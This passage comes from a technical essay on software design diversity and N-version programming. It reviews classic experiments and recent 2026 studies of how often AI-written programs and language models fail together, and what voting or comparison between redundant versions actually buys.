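Suppose that recipe A produces transformers and recipe B produces state-space models from the same text. Half of each recipe's hard inputs concern false claims in that text, which both learn, and the other half expose a weakness of its own architecture. If the difficulty is again 0.5 on each hard input, this is the case of half-overlapping hard inputs, and the pair fails together with probability 0.00125. Using a second architecture has halved the joint failures. Switching to yet another architecture would not reduce the rest as long as it learned the same false claims.

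Two networks can also work in completely different ways internally and still have the same difficulty function, and then a mixed pair is no better than two models of one kind. So how different two recipes look is a weak guide to whether the resulting models will fail together. When Nogueira and colleagues varied how programs were generated, changing the model had the largest effect on the correlation between failures, and changing the prompt had almost none.

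### Which baseline to test against

Knight and Leveson's test assumes that a given version is equally likely to fail on every input. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which reuses that test, lists shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the factors that could confound the result. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that a large enough test of this kind should reject independence for almost any realistic task, even if the builders shared nothing. Rejecting independence does not establish whether the versions fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone or because the versions have a common origin.

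The running example separates the two causes. Suppose that half of all models fail on each hard input. Two unrelated models fail together with probability 0.0025. Two others, fine-tuned from the same base model, fail on the same inputs and so fail together with probability 0.005. A test that assumes each model's failure rate is the same on every input rejects independence for both pairs, because they fail together 100 and 200 times as often as that assumption predicts. A per-question baseline predicts that two models will both fail on a given hard input with probability 0.25, or 0.0025 across all inputs. The unrelated pair matches this prediction, and the related pair fails together twice as often.

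Littlewood and colleagues give an exact formula for this separation. If one sorts the inputs into classes, the probability that two particular versions both fail is the product of their failure rates plus two covariance terms. One measures whether both versions do badly on the same classes, and the other whether they fail on the same inputs within a class. With the inputs divided into hard and easy, the terms are:

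| Pair | Product of rates | Between classes | Within classes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 0.000025 | 0.002475 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Models with one base | 0.000025 | 0.002475 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

A per-question baseline removes the between-class term, so any effect of lineage should appear in what remains. A safety calculation should still use the total, because the unrelated pair fails together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, even though it has no excess over the per-question baseline.

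A fair baseline also has to allow for some models being better than others. Littlewood and Miller pointed out that inputs and programs play symmetrical roles in the mathematics. A program that fails on one input is more likely to fail on the next, in the same way that an input one program fails on is more likely to make another fail. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allow for both effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a skill s and each question an easiness d and a sensitivity a, and the probability of a correct answer rises with a × s + d. They then measured how much pairs of models agreed beyond this prediction.

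They applied the method to 72 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and to 451 models on about 12,000 harder ones. When the baseline accounted only for each model's skill, most pairs appeared strongly correlated. Once it also accounted for differences in question difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Much of the agreement earlier researchers reported could therefore come from questions that are easy or hard for all the models.

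However, nobody knows the true difficulty of a question, so researchers have to estimate it from how many of their models fail. If those models all share a lineage, questions that the lineage handles badly look difficult in general. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty using only OpenAI models, the remaining correlations among those models were little more than noise. The correlations grew as the researchers added models from other developers. They found the same pattern in simple programs for predicting income. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, seemed uncorrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model to the comparison.

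Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. For example, a baseline could give each question a hidden label listing the models that will fail on it. Given that label, one model's failure provides no further information about another's. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which causes of agreement to set aside. To find out what architecture contributes, it makes sense to set aside difficulty common to models in general but not difficulty peculiar to one family. Researchers should estimate the common difficulty from as wide a range of models as possible, excluding the pair they are testing.

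Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, leave out the pair in this way, in a study of 38 models. Their concern is with matching wrong answers, which need a correction of their own because some wrong options tempt nearly everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, which corrects for their accuracy. But according to Jo and colleagues, its baseline treats all the wrong options as equally likely, so a tempting option would look like correlation between models. Tieman and Markou take the answer pairs in which at least one model is wrong, and calculate the share in which both should give the same wrong answer by chance:

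expected share = pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the error rates of the two models, and h is the average chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Only h is corrected for individual questions, while the fraction uses each model's overall error rate. Questions that are hard for all models can therefore still inflate the result, so the excess that Tieman and Markou find is not purely a sign of common ancestry.

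Error patterns that remain after a stricter correction may have a mundane cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali rotated the options but depended on one small model. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation. This left a marginally significant excess of shared structure, which Ali traced, after the fact, to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicate models. The result fits the idea that a good baseline isolates lineage, but such a marginal effect is weak evidence for it.

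### What the models leave out

The formulas describe averages over all the versions a process might produce, but an engineer relies on two particular programs, which may be much better or worse than the average pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two specific versions could fail on separate inputs even if every input is equally difficult for the process that produced them, just as a fair coin can land heads twice in a row.

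Usually, nobody can measure the difficulty function for a new project either, because that would take many versions of the same program. Van der Meulen could estimate difficulty functions only because thousands of people had submitted solutions to the same small problems. Salako and Strigini (2013) observe that experimental evidence on diversity is limited and hard to generalise, above all to highly reliable systems. In such systems, even the rate of joint failure is impractical to measure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the voted system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one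 in 100. To show by testing that such a system fails less than once in a billion executions, one would have to show that every pair of versions fails together less than once in a billion executions.

The models also describe versions at a single moment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the models to versions that improve through debugging. It examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to AI models if developers correct them against the same benchmarks.

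The assumption that fits AI worst is that each version is a separate random draw. Jo and colleagues could train their small neural networks and random forests five times from different random starts, which gives a real sample from a process. Training a large language model is so expensive that a recipe is usually run only once, and one draw reveals little about the rest of the distribution. Asking that model the same question many times shows only how much its own answers vary, while θ_A(x) describes how often other models from the same recipe would fail.

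The draws are also not separate when two models start from the same base weights or when one learns from the other's output. Littlewood and colleagues call Eckhardt and Lee's result the most pessimistic case within the two-process model, but that model still assumes separate draws. The two fine-tuned models in the example above fail together twice as often as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts, so even that formula can be too optimistic for models that share a base model.

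## What redundancy still buys when failures are correlated

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent, but voting among them still prevented most failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that a single program failed on an average of about 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37, averaged over every possible trio. Voting therefore reduced failures nineteenfold. If three programs with the average single-program failure rate had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 480-fold.

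The trios varied widely in reliability. Littlewood and colleagues note in their 2001 survey that some trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Three versions also cost more than one, so a fairer comparison is with a single version that receives the whole budget. Hatton (1997) made that comparison in *N-version design versus one good version* and concluded that several versions were significantly better, especially where failure is expensive.

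Hatton compared two ratios. The first is how many times less often a voted trio of ordinary versions fails than one ordinary version, which is 19 based on the averages above. The second is how many times less often a state-of-the-art program fails than an ordinary one. Hatton judged the first ratio to be larger, so he concluded that the money was better spent on more versions. He also expected the advantage to grow as software improved. If failures are independent, voting reduces the failure rate by a factor of roughly 1/(3p), where p is the failure rate of one version, so versions that fail a tenth as often make this factor ten times larger. Hatton assumed that correlated failures would slow this growth but not stop it.

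Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha asked whether a team with limited time and money should build one reliable program or three that vote, and found that one was almost always better. Which choice is better depends on how much extra effort improves a single program. If tripling the effort makes a program fail a hundred times less often, it is better to build one, but if it only halves the failure rate, a nineteenfold gain from voting makes three the better choice.

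Debugging usually brings diminishing returns, which supports Hatton's argument. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from large IBM systems in which a third of the faults that came to light each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault hardly changes reliability, whereas a second version can guard against many of them at once. They also describe an experiment in which professional programmers added a backup version to a command and control system, with a test to decide when to switch to it. The backup, which did not have to do everything the main program did, masked about 70% of the failures. That is a good return on a cheaper second program, but the result comes from a single pair of programs.

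### How the gain changes as programs improve

Hatton's forecast holds only if the gain from voting keeps rising as single versions get better. To test this, Littlewood and colleagues simulated a better development process by removing the worst programs from the Knight-Leveson set one at a time. The table gives failures per million inputs.

| Worst programs removed | Single version | Vote among three | Ratio |
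|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 32 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

The ratio falls at first, then rises as Hatton expected. Removing the single worst program halves the average failure rate but barely helps the vote, because the other two programs in a trio were already outvoting most of its failures. The last row is also uncertain, because it describes a vote that fails less than once in five million inputs and the experiment used only one million.

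The second set of data came from a larger experiment that NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored in 1985. Eckhardt, Knight and five colleagues analysed the data in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Cai, Lyu and Vouk describe the set-up in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). Twenty two-person teams of graduate students at four universities wrote Pascal programs for a navigation unit. Each program reads eight accelerometers, works out which have failed, and estimates the vehicle's acceleration from the rest. The programs went through 75 acceptance tests, then 1,196 certification tests, and finally more than 900,000 tests that simulated operation.

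Voting helped much less here than in the Knight-Leveson experiment. Bishop reports that the average trio still failed a quarter as often as a single version. Half of the versions had no known faults left, so between 60% and 80% of trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. But a tenth of the trios cut failures by 20% or less. Many versions shared nearly identical faults, mostly because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. One fault appeared in five of the twenty versions. Two dissimilar faults, both in the code that detects broken sensors, also produced many coincident failures. Both tended to cause wrong outputs at the moment a sensor's status changed.

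The experimenters ran the programs under six sensor conditions. Sorted by the failure rate of a single version, with failures per million inputs, the results are:

| Sensors already failed | New sensor failure | Single version | Vote among three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
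| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Littlewood and colleagues read this as the reverse of Hatton's trend, since voting helps least where the versions are most reliable. The comparison is imperfect because reliability varies here with how hard the conditions are, while the programs themselves stay the same. The researchers accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. Still, their modelling showed that the gain from voting could rise or fall as versions become more reliable, which undermines the claim that several versions are always better value.

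As versions improve, the benefit of voting depends on whether they also improve on the inputs where they tend to fail together. Suppose that versions fail with probability 0.2 on a hard 0.1% of inputs, with probability 0.01 on a further 10%, and never on the rest. Voting among three then reduces failures about ninefold. If better methods halve both probabilities, the reduction grows to about seventeenfold. If they instead eliminate only the failures on the larger group, a single version improves more than it would from halving, but voting reduces the remaining failures only about twofold.

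Cai and his co-authors repeated the navigation task in 2002 with a better process. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, 34 teams of four undergraduates worked in C from a corrected specification. Some mistakes recurred after 17 years. For example, eleven of the American teams and four of the Hong Kong teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, and testing caught it. After acceptance, only four of the 34 versions failed any of 100,000 further tests.

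Two pairs of those four programs failed together, on 25 and 32 tests. Based on the individual failure counts that Cai and colleagues give, independence would predict about 8 and 37. A third pair never failed together, although independence would predict about 17 coincident failures. Overall, there were about as many coincident failures as independence predicts. Four faulty programs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a clear specification and heavy testing can remove many of the faults that versions share.

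Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, studied far more programs. The programs came from a website Revilla runs at the University of Valladolid, where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems and an automatic judge marks them. The researchers took each author's first submission to each of 61 problems, 89,402 programs in all, and ran most of them on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. For each problem they calculated how often two random programs would both fail, then repeated the calculation as they removed the least reliable programs step by step.

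Unreliable programs failed nearly independently, but this did not last as the programs improved. The gain from pairing grew more slowly than independence predicts, then levelled off at around a hundredfold. The average gain was 68 for programs that failed on between one in 100 and one in 1,000 inputs. For programs that failed on between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, it was 135, where independence would give between 1,000 and 10,000.

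These averages hide large differences between problems. One problem asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to a given one. The best of the incorrect programs all failed on the same input, 9375, so pairing them gained nothing. The researchers also paired C programs with Pascal programs. Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in writing loops, but these pairs gained only about 13% more than random pairs. Changing the language changed the mistakes but did little to reduce joint failures, and the same may be true of changing a neural network's architecture.

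The programs were tiny and written without supervision, so the hundredfold figure should not be applied to aircraft software, let alone to AI models. The more useful finding is that redundancy still helped even though the programs did not fail independently. However, an engineer could not have calculated how much it would help from the reliability of the individual programs.

### What testing cannot establish

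The obvious remedy is to measure the joint failures of the system in question. Whether this is practical depends on how rare those failures have to be. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Running n copies in parallel divides the expected wait for the first failure by n, so 10,000 copies would need 114 years. A single failure is weak evidence, too. To tell this system reliably from one that is ten times worse, testers would have to wait for about three failures, which takes 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

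Butler and Finelli show why engineers can't save time by testing whether the versions fail independently and then multiplying their failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. If coincident failures instead happen once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a test lasting a century would still have a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

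A model that allows for some dependence has the same problem. Its formula would have to come from software that fails often enough to study, and nobody could check that the formula still holds for software that almost never fails. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence, but they cannot establish it at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require. Testing cannot show that a single version is this reliable either. Butler and Finelli conclude that the choice between redundancy and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental arguments.

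Testing can verify more modest reliability targets. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, and Littlewood and colleagues report that it completed a test long enough to support that figure. Testing also works for AI models that make mistakes fairly often. If two models are both wrong on the same 1% of inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs will show about a hundred joint failures, so testers can estimate the joint failure rate without assuming that the models fail independently. But the test inputs must resemble those the models will receive in use. And testing cannot rule out a failure that must never happen, such as an agent destroying a hospital's records, for a pair of models any more than it can for a pair of programs.

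### Two versions, a comparison and a safe state

Engineers adopted diverse software without proof of how much it helps, mostly in systems where they could make a disagreement between programs harmless. Ericsson used it for railway interlocking, the system that stops signals from sending trains into each other's path. Two programs work from the same information, and signals turn red if their outputs differ. According to Bishop, interlocking suits this method because the data are binary (a signal is on or off), so the comparison needs no tolerance for small differences.

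Nuclear plants often use redundant channels without comparing their outputs. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky) describes separate channels that each read the plant's sensors, any one of which can shut the reactor down. Canada's CANDU reactors also give two different computer systems their own shutdown mechanisms. This makes a one-out-of-two system, which shuts the reactor down unnecessarily whenever either channel raises a false alarm.

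Aircraft are harder because some of their controls cannot simply stop when programs disagree. On its A310, Airbus used two dissimilar programs to control the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. These can stop where they are if the programs disagree. The main flight controls of the later A320 family cannot, so Airbus arranged the computers in pairs. In each pair, one computer monitors a differently programmed partner, and the pair shuts itself down if their outputs differ too much. This is safe because another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over.

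As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in systems with diverse software. They treat this as weak evidence, since some of the disagreements between versions may have come from transient hardware faults, and well-made single versions might have done just as well. The certification of the Airbus aircraft did not rely on diversity. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, reasoning that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

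### AI systems without a safe default or a single right answer

Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, which van der Meulen quotes, the choice between a comparison and a majority vote depends on whether the system has a safe state. Systems without a safe state also need a rule for when no majority forms, such as taking the middle value or freezing the output until agreement returns.

Some uses of AI have a safe default. For example, two models can read the same medical scan or check the same payment for fraud, and pass the case to a person when they disagree. This fallback depends on how well those people judge the cases and whether they can handle the volume. If each model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the failures are independent, the models disagree on 9.5% of cases and are both wrong on 0.25%. If correlated failures make both wrong on 3%, they disagree on only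 4%. The correlated pair sends people less than half as much work, which may look like better performance, but it lets through twelve times as many errors. A low rate of disagreement is therefore not evidence of safety unless someone also checks a sample of the cases on which the models agree.

Other uses have no such default. A model steering a car at speed or defending a network during an attack cannot stop and wait for a person, and refusing to answer someone who describes a medical emergency can do harm. Airbus's solution applies in principle. When a pair of models disagrees, control passes to another pair, or to a simpler system that can at least stop the car. But this requires more models, and the backup helps only if it can handle the inputs that the first pair could not. Another option is to take the middle value of several outputs, which works for a steering angle but has no obvious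 meaning for a paragraph of advice.

Voting also works only if correct versions give the same output. The contest study excluded every problem with several correct answers, because two correct programs could disagree and be counted as a failure. Multiple-choice answers and numerical results meet this condition, but most written answers do not. Developers can sometimes compare only the part that matters, such as the recommended dose in a page of medical advice. Otherwise they need a check that judges each output separately. Van der Meulen tested simple checks of this kind on the contest programs. They reduced failures much less, and much less consistently, than a second version did, because catching the programmers' mistakes was largely a matter of luck. However, they remained as useful for reliable programs as for unreliable ones. A second AI model can check far more than a simple rule can,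 but it may share the first model's mistakes.

Tasks with many steps add another difficulty, which Bishop illustrates with railways. When two trains approach a junction, stopping either one may be equally correct, but the versions must agree on which. Suppose three trains approach a junction that can take only two. Each of three versions proposes a safe plan that holds back one train, but each picks a different train. If the voter decides each signal separately, every train gets two of three votes to proceed and all three enter the junction, so the voter has to choose between whole plans.

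AI agents that work on long tasks face this problem constantly. Two agents repairing the same program may change different files, and combining their edits by majority could produce a program that neither would have written. Agents that make different early choices also tend to move further apart, unlike the versions in many control systems, where fresh readings from the same plant correct small differences. Developers can make agents agree at fixed points, as engineers do with complex diverse programs, but Bishop warns that each such point constrains the design and may reduce diversity. Comparison is most promising just before an irreversible action, such as sending money or deleting files, because the question is usually narrow enough for a yes or no answer and not acting is often a safe state.

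## Repeating the test with programs written by AI

AI models can write dozens of versions of a small program cheaply, but the models learn from much of the same code and may pick up the same mistakes. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) suggested that AI models might share weaknesses, as people with similar teaching do. Thomas hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications. Three experiments from June and July 2026 provide some of that research.

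### Forty-eight versions of the launch interceptor

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus reran the Knight-Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run code and correct its own work. They used 23 models across five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Like the students, every agent received the specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, with no hint about algorithms.

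Forty-eight versions passed their 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve did not produce the required program, five produced a program that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents behind rejected versions got no chance to fix them.

Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a new reference program. Twenty-seven versions never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The average version failed on 387 inputs, compared with 698 for the students' programs. The two experiments generated their random inputs separately, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

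Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. The z statistic that Knight and Leveson used is 29.20, which again rules out independence. The observed count is a little under four times the expected count, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This makes the AI versions look less correlated than the students' programs, but the test counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or twenty.

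### The same wrong circle in 18 programs

Of the 429 coincident failures, 419 occurred on inputs on which the same group of versions failed. The published counts imply that this group contained 18 of the 48 versions, and that 16 of the 18 failed on those 419 inputs and no others. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty of these inputs was about 18/48, or 0.375.

The block included versions in all three languages. When Ron and colleagues tested each language separately, they found 419 coincident failures in each, where 24 were expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. (Shape of Code reports slightly different counts for each language but the same pattern.) They took the smaller excess in the combined set as a sign that mixing languages had made the versions more varied. But the excess would shrink even if language made no difference, because the same 419 inputs cause coincident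 failures in each language, so adding versions raises the expected number while barely changing the observed number.

The mistake behind the block was computing the wrong circle. Condition 9 of the launch interceptor program takes three points, separated in the list by given numbers of other points, and is true if they do not all fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 combines this with a similar test. The program should find the smallest circle that contains the three points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

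The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger than that, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be far larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, a correct program accepts these points, but a program that uses the circumcircle rejects them.

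Condition 2 applies the same check to consecutive points, yet most of the faulty versions got it right on every input. The likely reason is error masking, which Bishop described for this program. A list of 100 points contains 98 consecutive triples, and any one that really is too spread out will hide a mistake about the others. Condition 9 often has fewer triples, so a mistake about one of them is more likely to change the result. Even so, the fault changed the result on only 419 inputs in a million, which gave a version containing it a 92% chance of passing 200 acceptance tests.

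When two students made the same mistake about angles of 180 degrees, one's program failed far more often than the other's. In this test, 16 programs in three languages made the same mistake and failed on identical inputs. Changing the harness also did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 65% of same-harness pairs and 55% of different-harness pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Each harness ran its own set of models, so this also roughly compares pairs within and between AI developers.

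### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios. The average trio failed on 131 inputs, about a third of the 387 for a single version. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, in line with Hatton's argument that redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are correlated.

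However, much of that improvement depends on one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 combined. Its failure rate was about 1%, so it had only a 12% chance of passing acceptance testing. The right-hand column below shows the results without that program, recalculated from the published counts.

| | All 48 versions | Without the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of a single version | 387 | 173 |
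| Average failures of a voting trio | 131 | 123 |
| Reduction from voting | 3.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 115 | 31 |
| Coincident failures observed | 429 | 429 |

Without that version, voting prevents less than a third of failures. The students' programs also included one much worse than the rest, but when Littlewood and colleagues removed it, voting still reduced failures elevenfold. The block explains the difference. A trio fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members belong to the block, which is true of 31% of trios, and 31% of 419 is about 130. The circumcircle therefore accounts for almost every failure that remains after voting. Trios of students' programs failed on only 37 inputs in a million, even though the students' programs were less reliable individually.

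Voting did protect against an unlucky choice of version. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. The share of systems with no failures at all rose from 56% for single versions to 68% for trios. This protection is useful to someone who cannot tell a good version from a bad one, and 200 acceptance tests are not enough to do that. Someone who happened to choose Codex would have had no failures with just one version.

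Adding more versions would reduce failures only slowly. By the same arithmetic, a vote among five would still fail on about 111 inputs on average. A vote among all 48 would never fail, because no more than 18 of them failed on any one input, but few engineers would want to run that many programs to work around a single geometry mistake.

### A fault in the specification or in the geometry

According to the paper's abstract, many of the coincident failures occurred where the specification is particularly hard or ambiguous. Elsewhere in the paper, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The difference matters because rewriting the specification should remove the fault from every version at once if the specification misled the agents, but may not help if they understood the task and got the geometry wrong.

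The specification, which Knight and Leveson printed in full, is clear about the requirement that the main fault violates. Programs must check whether three points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Nothing in that wording suggests that the circle has to pass through the points. An author who computes the circumcircle solves a more familiar problem that usually has the same answer. This fits the conclusion of Brilliant and colleagues that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

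A smaller group of failures does come from the specification. Conditions 3 and 10 test whether an angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a given margin. Three points form two angles, one measured clockwise and one anticlockwise, which add to 360 degrees. According to the glossary, programmers can use either. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the program must compare numbers to six significant digits, which capture smaller differences between small numbers than between large ones. Suppose one angle is 0.1234561 radians and the limit is 0.1234569. To six digits these are 0.123456 and 0.123457, so the angle is below the limit. Measured in the other direction, the angle and its limit both round to 6.15973, so the program treats them as equal.

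Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle differently from the reference program, and each disagreement counted as a failure. The specification explicitly allows what they did, so it's hard to call these versions wrong. But this difference can account for at most ten of the 429 coincident failures. The other 419 involve the circle, so geometry explains the main result much better than ambiguity in the specification does.

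The experiment is also limited to one small program, and each combination of harness, model and language ran only once, so another run could produce a block of a different size. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen correct or incorrect solutions to it during training.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues tested many more tasks, giving 224 programming contest problems to twelve models in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt. They collected five programs from each combination, or 900 per problem. They had started with 1,651 problems and removed those that existing AI programs mostly solved or mostly failed, and those with short solutions. The remaining problems are good for studying how failures overlap, but not for estimating how often AI programs fail in everyday work.

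To be accepted, each program had to pass three basic tests, and 41% did not. Another 19% passed these but failed at least one later test. The researchers then simulated majority votes among three or five of the accepted programs.

A group of good programs can produce a reliable vote even if voting contributes nothing, so Nogueira and colleagues also measured what they call redundancy effectiveness. It is the share of the possible gain that voting achieves:

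redundancy effectiveness = (V − M) / (I − M).

Here M is the average reliability of the individual programs, V is the reliability of their vote, and I is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. Reliability means the chance of passing every test for a problem. To find I, the researchers assume that a program that fails F of T tests has probability F/T of failing any given test. They calculate the chance that a majority passes each test, then multiply these chances together. They add up the gains and the possible gains over many groups of programs before dividing.

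Suppose the programs are fully correct 88% of the time, a vote would be correct 96% of the time if they failed independently, and the actual vote is correct 90% of the time. Voting has gained 2 of a possible 8 percentage points, so its redundancy effectiveness is 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that voting did as well as it would with independent failures, and a negative value would mean that it lowered accuracy.

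The results for votes among three programs were:

| What the programs have in common or not | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The three figures in the right-hand column are close because most trios drawn at random mix models, languages and prompts, so each figure describes nearly the same set of trios. Effectiveness drops when the programs have something in common, and it drops most when they come from the same model. All twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more of their own programs. The mixed figure may slightly understate the benefit of mixing models, since a mixed trio can contain two programs from one model.

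When groups grew from three programs to five, the effectiveness of mixed groups stayed at about 0.44, while that of groups from a single model fell to 0.24. The best combination of two models was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures also overlapped least. Its effectiveness was 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, two of the weaker models, had negative effectiveness with five.

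In absolute terms, average reliability rose only slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which imply that only about 68% of the accepted programs passed every test, so the comparisons between groups are safer to rely on than the reliability figures themselves. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

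No other combination beat GPT-OSS alone either, partly because the models' failures were correlated and partly because the models differed in quality. If one model is much better than the others, they can outvote it when it is right. Nogueira and colleagues sensibly advise developers to test the best single model before paying for several. That advice assumes developers can identify the best model for their own task, but the launch interceptor experiment shows how easily a bad program can go undetected.

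### Hard tests and shared faults

The redundancy effectiveness figures depend on a baseline that treats every test as equally hard, so the 0.44 for mixed models reflects differences in test difficulty as well as any effect of shared training data. The gap between 0.27 and 0.44 is more informative because both figures come from the same problems and baseline.

To reduce the effect of difficulty, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests separately from edge cases, which use values at the limits of the problem, such as the largest permitted input. For each pair of programs, they calculated how many standard deviations the number of common failures was above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and they concluded that failures become more correlated on difficult inputs.

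The difference is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The score equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), so it grows with the number of tests T even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Dividing out this factor gives correlations of roughly 0.7 for the ordinary tests and 0.8 for the edge cases. If the three screening tests were taken from the ten ordinary ones, the difference disappears. The comparison between models gives better evidence of an effect. The gap between same-model and different-model scores grew from 0.36 on ordinary tests to 0.78 on edge cases, more than the number of tests alone would produce. Programs from the same model seem to be especially alike in how they handle edge cases.

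The researchers also read roughly 650 partly correct programs to find the faults behind the failures. In one problem, many programs used a method whose running time grows with the size of the input, although a much faster method existed, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. In another, the task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected. There, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. Several looked only at totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were laid out.

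Nogueira and colleagues regard the 16 patterns as an illusion of diversity. That is fair if the aim is to understand how models reason. But in a vote, programs that share a fault can still correct one another if they fail on different inputs. The circumcircle fault was worse for voting because it produced the same failures in every program that had it. The faults were also concentrated in particular models. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models never made that mistake.

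### Pairs of programs for three contest problems

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took three problems from the contest website that van der Meulen and Revilla had used. For each problem, they collected programs that people had submitted before AI models became common, and used 14 models to write up to 24,800 more in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They discarded every program that failed all its tests.

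The test measured a one-out-of-two system, which fails only when both of its programs fail. The measure, R, is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average failure rate of pairs. If the programs failed independently, R would be 1 divided by the failure rate of a single program.

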